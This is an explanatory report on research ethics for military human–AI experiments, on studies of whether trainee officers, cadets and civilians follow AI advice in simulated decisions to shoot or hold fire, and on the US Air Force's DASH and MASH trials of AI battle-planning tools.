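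In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board reviews the plan. A federal statute, 10 U.S.C. 980, generally bars the Defense Department from funding research on experimental subjects without their informed consent in advance. The department's detailed rules are in DoD Instruction 3216.02. Florida Atlantic University's *Investigator Guidance* (2022) summarises the department's requirements for the university's own researchers. Officers may not influence their subordinates' decisions about taking part, and neither officers nor senior non-commissioned officers may be present at recruitment, though they can volunteer separately. An independent ombudsman attends when researchers recruit a percentage of a unit. The guidance also describes a research monitor who can stop a study or remove someone from it. Teams would need to check the current instruction to know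 whether a monitor is required, but they can appoint one either way.

British studies need approval from a scientific committee and then from the Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee (MODREC), whose 16 expert and lay members are independent of the ministry. The ethics stage typically takes about two months. Applicants have to explain how they will deal with pressure on subordinates, cover possible effects on participants' careers in the information sheet, and name an independent contact, either a doctor or a "Volunteer Advocate". Participants can leave without giving a reason, and the standard consent form states that the ministry won't hold this against them. Anyone injured by the study can claim compensation without proving negligence.

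In Australia, the ethics committee will not consider an application unless the researchers already have organisational support and, where appropriate, a commander's approval in principle. The commander's approval gives researchers access to the unit, but each person must still consent. It may also add to the pressure on people to take part, because a commander who has approved a study may want it to succeed.

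The committee, DDVA HREC, serves the defence and veterans' departments. Its *Draft Standard Operating Procedures* (2026) require researchers to report serious adverse events and complaints within 72 hours and other adverse events within 30 days. If the committee suspends or ends its approval, researchers may not analyse the data any further or publish findings.

### Deception about the AI

Researchers who plant errors have to leave them out of the briefing, because an operator who knows that the label on clip 17 is wrong will not follow it. Telling participants something false, such as that a hidden person's answers come from an AI, needs a stronger justification than this omission. In the study of hurried operators, the team can truthfully say that the labels are recorded and that it will explain the full purpose afterwards. It does not need to claim that the force's own software produced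 the labels, which the researchers wrote themselves.

*Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* quotes three conditions for withholding information from participants, set by the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics. Withholding must be truly necessary to the study, not just convenient for the investigator. The undisclosed risks must be no more than minimal, and there must be an adequate plan to debrief participants, when appropriate, and share the results with them. A team can test whether withholding is necessary by telling a few operators in a pilot that some labels are deliberately wrong. If they behave much like operators who weren't told, the team has little reason to withhold this information, though a small pilot can only rule out large differences.

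In the debriefing, researchers should say which labels were wrong, who wrote them and why, and then offer participants another chance to withdraw their data. Ideally they do this the same day. But operators who know about the planted errors may tell colleagues who have not yet taken part, so researchers often want to wait until the last session. They should wait only if nobody will use the real software in the meantime.

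Telling people that a belief is false doesn't always correct it. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Students given high scores still rated their ability more highly than the others did, even after the researchers explained that the scores were made up. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how such beliefs can outlast the evidence for them.

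An operator who saw one label in 10 go wrong during a study might distrust real software that gets only one in 20 wrong. An operator whose labels secretly came from a person who made no mistakes might trust the real software too much. Researchers can show these operators how the real software labels the same clips, explain why first impressions persist, and then ask them to predict how many of the next 20 labels will be wrong. They can repeat the exercise until the predictions are roughly right. If the real error rate is too secret to share, the study should use an invented product name and a different screen design, so that participants have less reason to connect the two.

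### Distress, fatigue and body sensors

Some participants will have killed people or lost friends on operations, and a simulated strike may bring back those memories. Researchers should state plainly in the invitation that the exercise will show people, including children, in danger. A clinician outside the unit can screen volunteers in private and tell the researchers only whether each one is suitable.

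Designers can also remove scenes that the research question doesn't need. A study of whether operators follow a wrong label can end each clip at the decision, without showing the explosion. If the question is whether seeing the consequences changes the next decision, the clip has to show the explosion, and a clinician has to be present during the sessions.

The debriefing can distress participants. An operator may learn that he "killed" a farmer because the researchers planted an error. The researchers can help by explaining that they chose a convincing error, but they shouldn't say that everyone makes this mistake unless most people did. Someone should call participants the next day and again after two weeks. Participants also need to know whether asking for help will create a medical record that their commanders can see.

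Organisers of a study of tired operators need to limit how long participants stay awake and protect them after they leave the simulator. Someone who has been awake for 20 hours should not drive home or go straight to guard duty with a loaded weapon. Organisers can provide beds and arrange the next day's roster with the unit before the study begins.

A heart-rate monitor used to measure stress can also reveal an irregular heartbeat, which could end a pilot's career. Consent therefore has to cover who will look at the recording, whether they will tell the participant and whether they must tell anyone else. British applicants may need to prepare a letter to participants' doctors about unexpected medical findings. Researchers shouldn't record heart rate unless a hypothesis depends on it.

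### People outside the study

Civilians near a live trial have not agreed to take part. Organisers can keep drones away from houses, tell residents when flights will happen and delete footage of passers-by. A safety officer who is not running the experiment should be able to ground the aircraft.

Role players face different risks. People who fled a war sometimes play villagers in exercises set in places like the one they left, and soldiers shouting at them may frighten them even if the rifles are unloaded. Role players should see the scenes in advance and be free to refuse any of them. Everyone also needs a phrase that stops the action. British forces use "no duff" to mark a message as real during an exercise. If researchers record and analyse what role players do, the role players are also participants in the study and need to give consent.

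The people in real drone video are the hardest to protect, because researchers usually can't find them to ask for consent, and some may be dead. Blurring faces may not be enough if neighbours could recognise a courtyard, and a man wrongly labelled "armed" could be harmed if the clip leaked. Filming actors avoids these problems but is somewhat less realistic. If a team needs real video, perhaps because the software performs differently on staged scenes, it should explain to the ethics committee why actors would not do, and cut any footage of deaths.

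British rules are stricter about captured people, barring them from all research except minimal-risk social surveys meant to improve their conditions.

### Secrecy, sponsors and suppliers

Participants accept these risks partly because others may learn from the results. Under British policy, researchers make both positive and negative findings accessible, but security-sensitive research is exempt. MODREC still receives a summary within a year of the study ending, which includes the main findings and any plans to publish them and give participants feedback. Australia's draft procedures require clearance from a sponsor at the level of a one-star officer or above, and Defence can prohibit publication.

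Some secrecy is justified. If an enemy learns that the software mistakes long tools for rifles at dusk, he can send men with shovels to waste the operators' time. Findings about people can be sensitive too. If he learns that staff stop opening source films when they get more than 40 nominations an hour, he can work out how many decoys to build. But an office that wants to buy the software could also use secrecy to hide a bad result, and anyone reading the published studies would then think such systems are safer than they are.

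| Subject | Usually publishable | Often withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | "Time pressure increases reliance on wrong labels" | The mission or unit that prompted it |
| Method | Sample size, random assignment, rate of seeded errors | Sensor settings and real video |
| Results | Reliance rates with an invented system | The fielded system's error rate and weak points |
| Welfare | Numbers of withdrawals and adverse events | Details that identify a participant |

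Researchers can register even a secret plan. Before the first session, they add a long random string to the protocol, run it through a program that produces a short code called a cryptographic hash, and publish the code. The code reveals nothing useful about the plan, but any later change to the document would produce a different code. A reviewer with clearance can then check that the team didn't change its hypothesis after seeing the results. Before the study starts, the sponsor should also agree in writing to remove only information on a list of protected subjects, and to give reasons for each cut.

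Suppliers also have an interest in the result. British applicants have to name any commercial partner, declare conflicts of interest and explain how they will keep funders from influencing the analysis. Participants have to know who is paying. A supplier should not choose which errors the study includes, hold the only copy of the data or be able to veto publication. A supplier's own staff, like the participants in the British site-defence study, make poor volunteers because they have an employer to please, even without a military hierarchy.

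### One simulator study under review

Suppose a team wants to compare an ordinary briefing with special training, using 126 qualified drone operators who each judge 50 clips, five of them wrongly labelled. The clips come from real missions. Operators wear an eye tracker and a heart-rate strap, and an engineer from the supplier looks after the software. An ethics committee might ask for these changes:

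| Risk | Safeguard | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Operators feel ordered to join | Civilian recruiter; 24 hours to decide; equal time off duty for all | Pause recruitment if a superior asks who declined |
| Mistakes affect careers | Coded logs; list of names held outside the unit | Suspend the study if a commander obtains an individual score |
| False beliefs about the real software | Invented product name; same-day debriefing with new clips | Pause sessions if an operator is due to use the real software before a debriefing |
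| Distress | Private screening; clips end at the decision; calls after one day and two weeks | End a session on request; pause the study after one serious reaction, or three milder ones in the first 20 people |
| Fatigue | No sessions after night duty | Postpone if the operator has slept less than five hours |
| Unexpected heart findings | Remove the strap, since no hypothesis uses it | End the session if anyone feels ill |
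| Exposure of people in the video | Film the scenes again with actors | Withdraw a clip if it identifies a bystander |
| Supplier influence | Engineer stays outside and logs every change | Halt sessions after an unlogged change |
| Disclosure of military weaknesses | Agreed list of protected subjects; separate secret annex | Halt data sharing if protected details leak |

Reaching the limit of three milder reactions would strongly suggest that the team's estimate of how many operators need follow-up was too low. If that estimate were 2% and correct, the chance of three or more among the first 20 would be about 0.7%. But the limit is weak protection on its own. If the true rate were 15%, the study would still have about a 40% chance of getting through the first 20 people without a pause. The committee should therefore review the count again after 40 and 80 people.

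If the team abandons the study, it still has to debrief everyone who took part, including operators who finished weeks earlier and may believe the labels were real.

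## Simulated decisions to shoot or hold fire

In several experiments, people decided whether to kill someone on a screen after receiving advice from what they believed was an AI. The results conflict. Australian trainee officers showed no measurable response to an AI's labels, while American students and online volunteers usually changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, even though its advice was random.

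### Trainee officers at a remote gun

Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, most of them in their third year. Each played a gunner who used a remotely controlled weapon to protect a reconnaissance patrol 500 metres away. They watched clips of about 20 seconds, aimed a crosshair with a mouse, and either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out. According to the briefing, civilians in the area carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not make someone an enemy. Trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

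The researchers filmed two scenes in 12 versions each. In the cabin clips, a person comes out of a cabin towards a member of the patrol, wearing military or civilian clothes and carrying a rifle or a camera. In the street clips, a man or a woman walks past with a gun or a phone. A third of the versions had correct labels, a third had wrong labels and a third had none. The labels imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial program that draws boxes round objects and names them. Each trainee saw six versions of each scene in random order. The correct decision was to shoot if the person produced a rifle or gun and to hold fire if the person produced a camera or phone.

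*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer account by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes two rounds of the experiment. The labels made no detectable difference to the 54 trainees in the first round, in August 2024. The researchers suspected that the footage was so clear that nobody needed labels, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 trainees in September.

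To separate the influence of each feature, they used logistic regression, which estimates how each one changes *p*, the chance of a correct decision:

log(p / (1 − p)) = intercept + sum of (coefficient × code)

The code for the object is −1 for a rifle and 1 for a camera, and the other features have similar codes. For someone in military clothing with a wrong label in clear footage, the published coefficients give:

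Rifle: 0.84 + 1.72 + 0.27 − 0.14 = 2.69, so p ≈ 94%

Camera: 0.84 − 1.72 + 0.27 − 0.14 = −0.75, so p ≈ 32%

The four terms are the intercept, the object, the clothing and the label. Only the object differs between the two lines. Its coefficient is −1.72 with a standard error of 0.18, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −2.07 to −1.37, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. By this estimate, trainees wrongly shot about two-thirds of the people carrying the camera, which the researchers attribute to the camera's unusual shape.

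Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also write that trainees in the clear round were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% when they should have shot, and suggest that trainees hesitated to pull the trigger. Their own model implies the opposite. The percentages make more sense if 96% of the trainees' decisions to hold fire were correct but only 69% of their shots were. In that case, nearly a third of the shots hit someone holding a camera or a phone.

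### What "no effect" leaves open

None of the label coefficients was statistically significant, so the data are compatible with labels having no effect, but also with effects large enough to matter. The intervals below are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors. The last two columns convert these intervals into accuracy for a clip midway between the extremes on every other feature.

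| Clips | Coefficient for a correct label (standard error) | 95% confidence interval | Average accuracy | Accuracy with a correct label could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin, clear | 0.00 (0.21) | −0.41 to 0.41 | 70% | 61–78% |
| Cabin, blurred | 0.14 (0.30) | −0.45 to 0.73 | 47% | 36–64% |
| Street, clear | 0.44 (0.39) | −0.32 to 1.20 | 95% | 93–98% |
| Street, blurred | −0.27 (0.40) | −1.05 to 0.51 | 95% | 87–97% |

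The raw percentages are equally imprecise. In clear footage, trainees were right on 78.6% of clips with correct labels and 75.9% with wrong ones. If each decision is treated as independent, the true gap could be from 5 points in favour of wrong labels to 11 points in favour of correct ones. In blurred footage, trainees did slightly better with wrong labels (72.2%) than with correct ones (69.4%), and the true gap could be from 15 points in favour of wrong labels to 9 in favour of correct ones. (The longer account gives these percentages for the cabin clips, but they match the totals for both scenes together.) The experiment therefore cannot rule out an effect of ten extra correct decisions in every 100, which would be large enough to interest any army.

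One label result came close to significance. In the blurred cabin clips, the coefficient for having no label was −0.55 with a standard error of 0.31, which suggests that trainees did worse without labels. That is about 1.8 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Clothing in the clear cabin clips has almost the same ratio of coefficient to standard error, yet the published table marks it as significant. With eight label coefficients, a ratio this large would turn up by chance roughly half the time, so the result is weak evidence that labels helped.

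The published model could also miss an effect that depends on the object, because it has no term to detect one. If any box on the screen made trainees more likely to shoot, they would make more correct decisions about rifles and fewer about cameras, and the two changes could cancel out.

### Why the trainees may have ignored the labels

Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees discounted the labels because the briefing had said they could be wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot test it because all the trainees heard the same warning.

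A better reason to ignore the labels is that half of them were wrong, so they were no more useful than a coin toss. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake. Because the clips came in random order, the researchers could use their existing data to check whether the labels had more influence before that mistake.

The labels may also have given trainees the wrong kind of information, because they identified objects while the trainees' orders depended on hostile intent. Trainees reported watching body language and movement, which they thought an automated system would struggle to interpret. They also had plenty of time to watch, and some found the 20-second clips too slow to feel urgent.

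Blurring the footage was meant to make trainees need the labels. Accuracy was 78% in the clear round and 69% in the blurred round, but trainees in the blurred round were more confident, even when they were wrong. They also said the labels influenced them more. With blurred footage, the most common answers were that correct labels had helped (38%) and that wrong labels had hurt (45%), whereas with clear footage most said that correct labels had made no difference. The two rounds had different participants, with second-year students making up 44% of the blurred round and none of the clear one, which may explain some of the difference in results.

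Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the ethical worry about such software is premature. This conclusion is stronger than these results support, especially for poor visibility, which they tested with only 27 people. Dobos and colleagues are more careful. They write that it would be too hasty to expect no effect on a real battlefield.

### Random advice before a drone strike

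*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 students in a Californian laboratory and another with 423 American adults online. The adviser was a scripted robot that could not analyse images. The results therefore concern how people treat advice from a machine they think is competent, regardless of what current systems can do.

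Participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A tick on a photograph meant enemies and a tilde (~) meant civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered and rated their confidence, the robot gave its opinion. It agreed with them in half the trials and disagreed in the rest, regardless of who was right. Participants answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times and never learned whether they had been right.

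The researchers tried to make the stakes feel real. They showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also told them that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so that refusing to fire was not a safe choice. The robot introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the final decision was theirs.

| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
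|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Missile decision went against their first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Almost nobody switched when the robot agreed, so being asked twice does not explain the changes. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell by 18 points in the laboratory and 24 online. Over all 12 trials, it fell by roughly 9 and 12 points.

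The robot's appearance made little difference. Students responded similarly to a life-sized humanoid in the room and to a projection of it. Online, people changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with an animated humanoid and 65% with a box-like machine that gave its verdict as text.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and argue that participants might have inferred that a robot that disagreed with them half the time was faulty. But a perfect adviser would also disagree half the time with someone who was guessing, and many participants felt they were guessing. Their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 out of 100. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Participants may have been reasonable to defer to the robot given what they knew, even though doing so made their answers worse.

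In the laboratory, people who deferred to the robot had been less sure of their first answer. Their initial confidence averaged 49, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed. In both experiments, advice to spare someone was also more persuasive than advice to kill, as people changed "enemy" to "ally" more readily than the reverse.

### Belgian cadets and the feeling of responsibility

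When a case has no clear right answer, researchers can still detect an AI's influence by giving the AI a known leaning. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Adriana Salatino and her colleagues asked military cadets to play drone operators deciding whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets completed one block of trials without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI.

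AI input influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases. Cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. An indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in the morally difficult cases, which is compatible with the drop in reported responsibility because the two changes came with different conditions.

The same researchers then added time pressure in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). They gave 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with and without AI advice. Participants attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified and 2% of those where it was clearly wrong. In the difficult cases, where an attack could harm civilians or infrastructure but holding back could endanger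 allied troops, they attacked 60% of the time.

The researchers expected hurried participants to rely more on the AI, but they report no effect of either the AI or the time limit on how often people attacked. Attack rates are a poor measure of reliance because, if the AI recommended attacking in 60% of the difficult cases, people who always obeyed it and people who always ignored it could both attack 60% of the time. To tell them apart, the researchers would need to report how often participants' decisions matched the AI's advice. The published test statistics imply that this analysis covers only about 28 of the 36 participants.

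The clearest result is that participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had AI or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 69 with AI and 75 without it, and 71 when they had four seconds to decide and 73 when they had 15. Both differences are statistically significant, but participants still felt largely responsible. They rated their responsibility after seeing a picture of each decision's outcome, so a rating may partly reflect how well the decision turned out.

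Salatino and colleagues interpret the lower responsibility ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that hurried people may rely too much on automation. But people with four seconds to decide may feel less responsible because they had no chance to think, even if they didn't rely on the machine. Salatino and colleagues cite better evidence from Tatasciore and Loft (2024), who found that people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the AI's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25.

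### Explaining the conflict

The Australian and American experiments can be compared by how much more accurate people were when the advice was right than when it was wrong. In Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory, people's final answers matched the robot's in 98.8% of trials when it agreed with them and 58.3% when it disagreed, or about 79% overall. The robot was right about half the time. People who match such an adviser 79% of the time will be right in roughly 79% of cases when it is right and 21% when it is wrong, a gap of nearly 60 points. If they follow right advice more readily than wrong advice, both percentages rise but the gap stays the same. In the clear Australian clips, the gap was about 3 points and probably no more than 11, so the difference between the experiments is far too large to be due to chance.

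The table also includes the Belgian experiment with time limits and the three-month study by Tossell and colleagues, in which cadets weighed the lives of soldiers against those of civilians.

| | Dobos and colleagues | Holbrook and colleagues | Salatino and colleagues | Tossell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 81 Australian trainee officers | 135 students, 423 adults online | 36 Belgian cadets and officers | 62 US cadets |
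| Evidence | Video on screen throughout | Symbols that had disappeared | Scenario details, read before the advice | Written dilemma with no fact to check |
| Advice | Names of objects | "Enemy" or "ally" | Recommendation before the decision | Minimise total deaths |
| Briefing on errors | Labels may be wrong | Robot is fallible | None reported | None reported |
| Stakes in the scenario | One person and a patrol | Civilians, including children | Civilians, allies and infrastructure | Millions of deaths |
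| Effect on decisions | None detected | Most changed their answer after disagreement | None reported | About half changed their answer |

Both the Australians and the Americans received a warning about errors, so the warning alone cannot explain the difference. The Australians could see when a label did not fit an object, whereas the Americans had no way to tell when the robot was wrong.

Military training is another possible explanation. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, and Israeli personnel who used a replica of a real targeting aid tended to reject its advice. But the Belgian cadets responded to their AI's leaning, and Tossell and colleagues' cadets responded to their advisers' recommendations. The median answer among Tossell and colleagues' cadets moved from 2 to 3 after the first recommendation, on a five-point scale from saving all the civilians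 to saving all the soldiers. Of the 30 who changed their answers, 16 returned to their original choice after hearing the opposite recommendation. Training evidently does not stop advice from influencing people, at least when the question is about values.

The military setting can change how people weigh lives. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021) had Air Force cadets and civilian students control a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and choose between one life and five. Participants became less willing to sacrifice the one person as that person's social value rose, especially on a military mission. Differences in the stories participants heard may therefore explain part of the conflict between results, but hardly a gap of almost 60 points.

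A more likely cause is whether people could still see the evidence. The Americans had only a fading memory to weigh against the robot's opinion, and they deferred to the robot more often when they were less sure. The Australians could keep looking at the evidence and felt sure of what they saw even in the blurred round, which may be why blurring did not make the labels matter.

The question the advice answered could be just as important. "Enemy" answered the question the Americans faced, but a label on a rifle answered only part of the Australians' question. The Americans also had to commit to an answer before the robot openly contradicted them, whereas a trainee could overlook a label without rejecting anyone's opinion. *Exploring Enhanced Military Ethics and Legal Compliance through Automated Insights* (Lekea, Lekeas and Topalnakos, 2023) describes a Greek pilot experiment with more direct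 advice. Players of a shooting game have very little time to choose whom to shoot, and a wearable device tells them which course of action to prefer or avoid. The researchers also ask whether guidance from a person would affect players more.

One experiment could separate the effect of visible evidence from the effect of more relevant advice. All participants would watch the cabin clips and receive advice from an AI that is right nine times in ten. Half would see the video until they decided, while the other half would lose the video link one second after the object came into view. Within each half, some would see a label naming the object and the rest a recommendation to shoot or hold fire. Everyone would get the same briefing, and nobody would give an answer before the advice appeared.

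If seeing the evidence protects people from wrong advice, they should follow wrong advice more often after the video link drops, whether the advice is a label or a recommendation. If the relevance of the advice matters more, they should follow wrong recommendations more often than wrong labels, even while they can see the video. Participants could also rate their confidence after each of a few clips shown without advice, to check whether losing the link made them doubt themselves.

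If wrong advice misleads 10% of people who can still see the video and 25% of those who cannot, the sample-size formula used earlier gives 97 trials with wrong advice in each of the four groups. With five such trials per person and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, each group needs about 174 trials, or 35 people, for a total of 140 people. Researchers should recruit both cadets and civilians and divide each evenly among the groups. If the civilians follow wrong advice much more often than the cadets under identical conditions, some of the conflict comes from who took part.

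## Experiments with command staffs and wargames

In the experiments on shooting or holding fire, one person received one label or recommendation at a time. A headquarters staff has to produce a whole plan that sets out which aircraft will attack which targets, along with the refuelling, jamming and timing. Since 2025, the US Air Force has been testing how well AI can draft such plans, in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming).

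Each sprint takes place in Las Vegas and gives programmers about two weeks to build tools. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, then try the tools on simulated problems. The Advanced Battle Management System Cross-Functional Team (the ABMS team) organises the sprints. It also created the Transformational Model, which breaks battle management into separate decisions so that a small program can help with each one. In May 2026 the ABMS team held a larger event, MASH, which linked several of these programs.

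| Event | Who took part | Task | Result without AI | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, summer 2025 | US and Canadian staff | Problems such as strikes and refuelling | Baseline | Seven times as fast, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Air Force battle managers | Choosing weapons for targets | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds |
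| DASH 3, September 2025 | US, Canadian and British operators | Courses of action for air, sea, space and cyberspace | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | US Air Force and Space Force operators | Three linked decisions, ending in courses of action | One task in 50–60 minutes (one captain's estimate) | Five or six tasks in that time (same estimate) |

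### Fast plans with subtle errors

In DASH 1, the staff worked through one scenario by conventional methods and then a similar one with AI, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Because the run with AI came second, some of the gain may have come from practice, as in Kass's exercise with new sensors. Practice alone is unlikely to make a staff seven times as fast, but it could explain some of the extra valid solutions. Programmers wrote many of the tools during the event, so an early run without AI was hard to avoid. A second run without AI at the end would have shown how much the staff had improved on their own.

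Six companies and one military team built tools for DASH 2. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reported that these tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and were as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the ABMS team, was more cautious. He told reporters that the AI had produced ten plans in the time it takes to read a sentence or two, but that they "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted his remarks with a press release from days earlier, in which a colonel declared that human-machine teaming was "no longer theoretical".

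The errors Claude described were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives his example of a plan that used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, when clouds can hide the target from their sensors. An officer has to know both the weapon and the forecast to catch this error.

The press release and the general could both be right, because software can be as accurate as people and still be unreliable if people often make mistakes. Neither account gives the people's error rate. The Department of War also said that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90% in one case. The 70% was the result in the experiment, so the higher figure appears to be an estimate.

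Breaking Defense calculated that the AI planned about 400 times as fast as the staff, but that rate is for unchecked plans. If an officer needs two minutes to check each of the AI's ten plans, they are all ready after about 20 minutes. People who check their plans while writing them have three after 16 minutes, so the AI is then less than three times as fast.

A staff cannot check every solution when software generates thousands of them. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, a person would need more than 100 hours to read one tool's output. In practice a staff would read only the few solutions at the top of the list, so researchers need to test how the software ranks its solutions as well as how many are valid.

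### Comparing 48% with 97%

The best-known figures come from DASH 3, in which operators had an hour to solve problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. In the Air Force's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 48% of people's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97% for the best tool.

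Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the ABMS team, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training. Most of the operators knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators normally work on classified networks with real performance data, but the experiment used unclassified approximations. They also had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, and they forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure.

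A staff using its own equipment to plan a routine airstrike would probably do better than 48%. The test doesn't measure how well people do the work they trained for. It was still reasonable for the purposes of the Air Force, which wants a system that plans across all the services, and a real war may also bring unfamiliar problems.

Before the experiment, the best tool's developers had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for the software. The operators had no such help, so some of the 49-point gap may come from tidier data rather than better planning. Researchers could find out how much by giving one group of operators the tidied data without the AI. In a war, someone would have to repeat this preparation whenever the information changed, so the tool's planning time should include it.

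Choosing the best of several tools also overstates how well the software performs. Suppose seven tools were equally good, each producing viable plans 80% of the time, and each submitted 30 plans. By luck alone, the top scorer would typically reach about 90%, and in roughly one contest out of 14 it would reach 97%. The human figure of 48% describes typical performance, and the best crew may have scored far higher. To remove the effect of luck, researchers could pick the best tool on one set of problems and report its score on another.

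Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the number of plans the percentages are based on. If people submitted 25 plans and 12 passed, the 95% confidence interval would be about 30% to 67%, and it would be wider if the same crew wrote several of the plans.

Weather had caused trouble in DASH 2 but played a smaller part in the simulation. The software could not fully model it, so staff added effects such as closed airfields and delays by hand. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3. But if a tool never had to match a sensor to the cloud cover, its 97% result can't show that the developers had fixed mistakes in that task.

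The speed figures are also slightly inconsistent. Ohlund said the tools were up to 90% faster than people, which would cut 19 minutes to nearly two, but also that they took less than one minute, which is about 95% faster. The figures may refer to different tools or tasks, but the AI was much faster by either one.

The gap in quality is also too large to dismiss. It is good evidence that well-prepared software can keep track of 20 pages of new data better than people under stress, but weak evidence that software plans better than an experienced staff, which a reader might conclude from "48% against 97%".

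### Who judged the plans, and what nobody scored

Viability is a judgement, so it matters who evaluates the plans. Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated them, and Henley doesn't identify the judges. Readers can't tell whether the judges knew which plans came from software, or how often two judges agreed.

It is also unclear what standard DASH 3 used to judge a plan viable. Kase, Hung and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* that the US Army screens a course of action by asking, among other things, whether it would accomplish the mission within the limits of time, space and resources. If DASH 3 used a similar test, a plan that barely worked and an excellent one would both count as viable. Ohlund's list of what the tools considered includes risk, fuel, timing and routes but not civilians,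 so a plan could perhaps pass without anyone having considered the harm it would cause them.

The ABMS team also had an interest in the outcome, because it designed the framework behind the tools and then ran the experiment. Judgments from an outside panel would be more convincing, but someone would first have to retype every plan in the same format, because the judges could otherwise easily tell from the writing whether software or officers produced it.

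The published DASH 3 results also lack a score for people using the best tool, although that is how the Air Force intends to use it. They include one figure for people alone and one for the tool alone. Without a score for the two together, nobody can calculate the team gain, which is their combined accuracy minus the accuracy of whichever does better alone. The final demonstrations in DASH 2 did compare people alone with people using AI, but the published percentages and speeds mostly describe the software's output.

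The missing score could be higher or lower than 97%. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the DASH 3 operators, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Operators who treat a draft as a starting point will rewrite parts of it. They may fix an error, for example by adding a missing refuelling aircraft, or introduce one, for example by moving a strike by ten minutes without moving the jamming to match.

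Each crew could solve some problems alone and others with an AI tool, in varying order. Judges would score the tool's draft and the crew's final version separately. Researchers could also plant an error in a few drafts by assigning an infrared-guided weapon to a target under heavy cloud, which would block its sensor, and count how many crews approve it. Together, these measures would show whether a crew improves most drafts but misses the error, or catches the error but makes good plans worse, and these problems need different remedies.

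### Linking three tools together

DASH 3 covered one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for turning a problem into an executable plan, and MASH linked three. Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, lists the three as recommending what can be done about a target, ranking the weapons or other means of doing it, and adding the support that the chosen option needs. Six companies and a military team built tools for these steps, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools. Space Force members took part alongside Air Force battle managers for the first time, and four allied countries observed.

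In each simulation, the three tools came from different developers, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Errors can accumulate when tools are linked this way. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, three tools that are each right 97% of the time will all be right in 91% of cases, and three that are each right 90% of the time will all be right in 73%. Across all 13 steps, tools that were 97% accurate at each step would produce an entirely correct chain only 67% of the time.

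A person who checks the output between two steps can catch an error before the next tool builds on it, though the check uses some of the time the tools save. Later tools may make an early error harder to see. A battle manager who receives a complete plan, with tankers and jammers in place, may not question whether the first tool chose a sensible action against the target.

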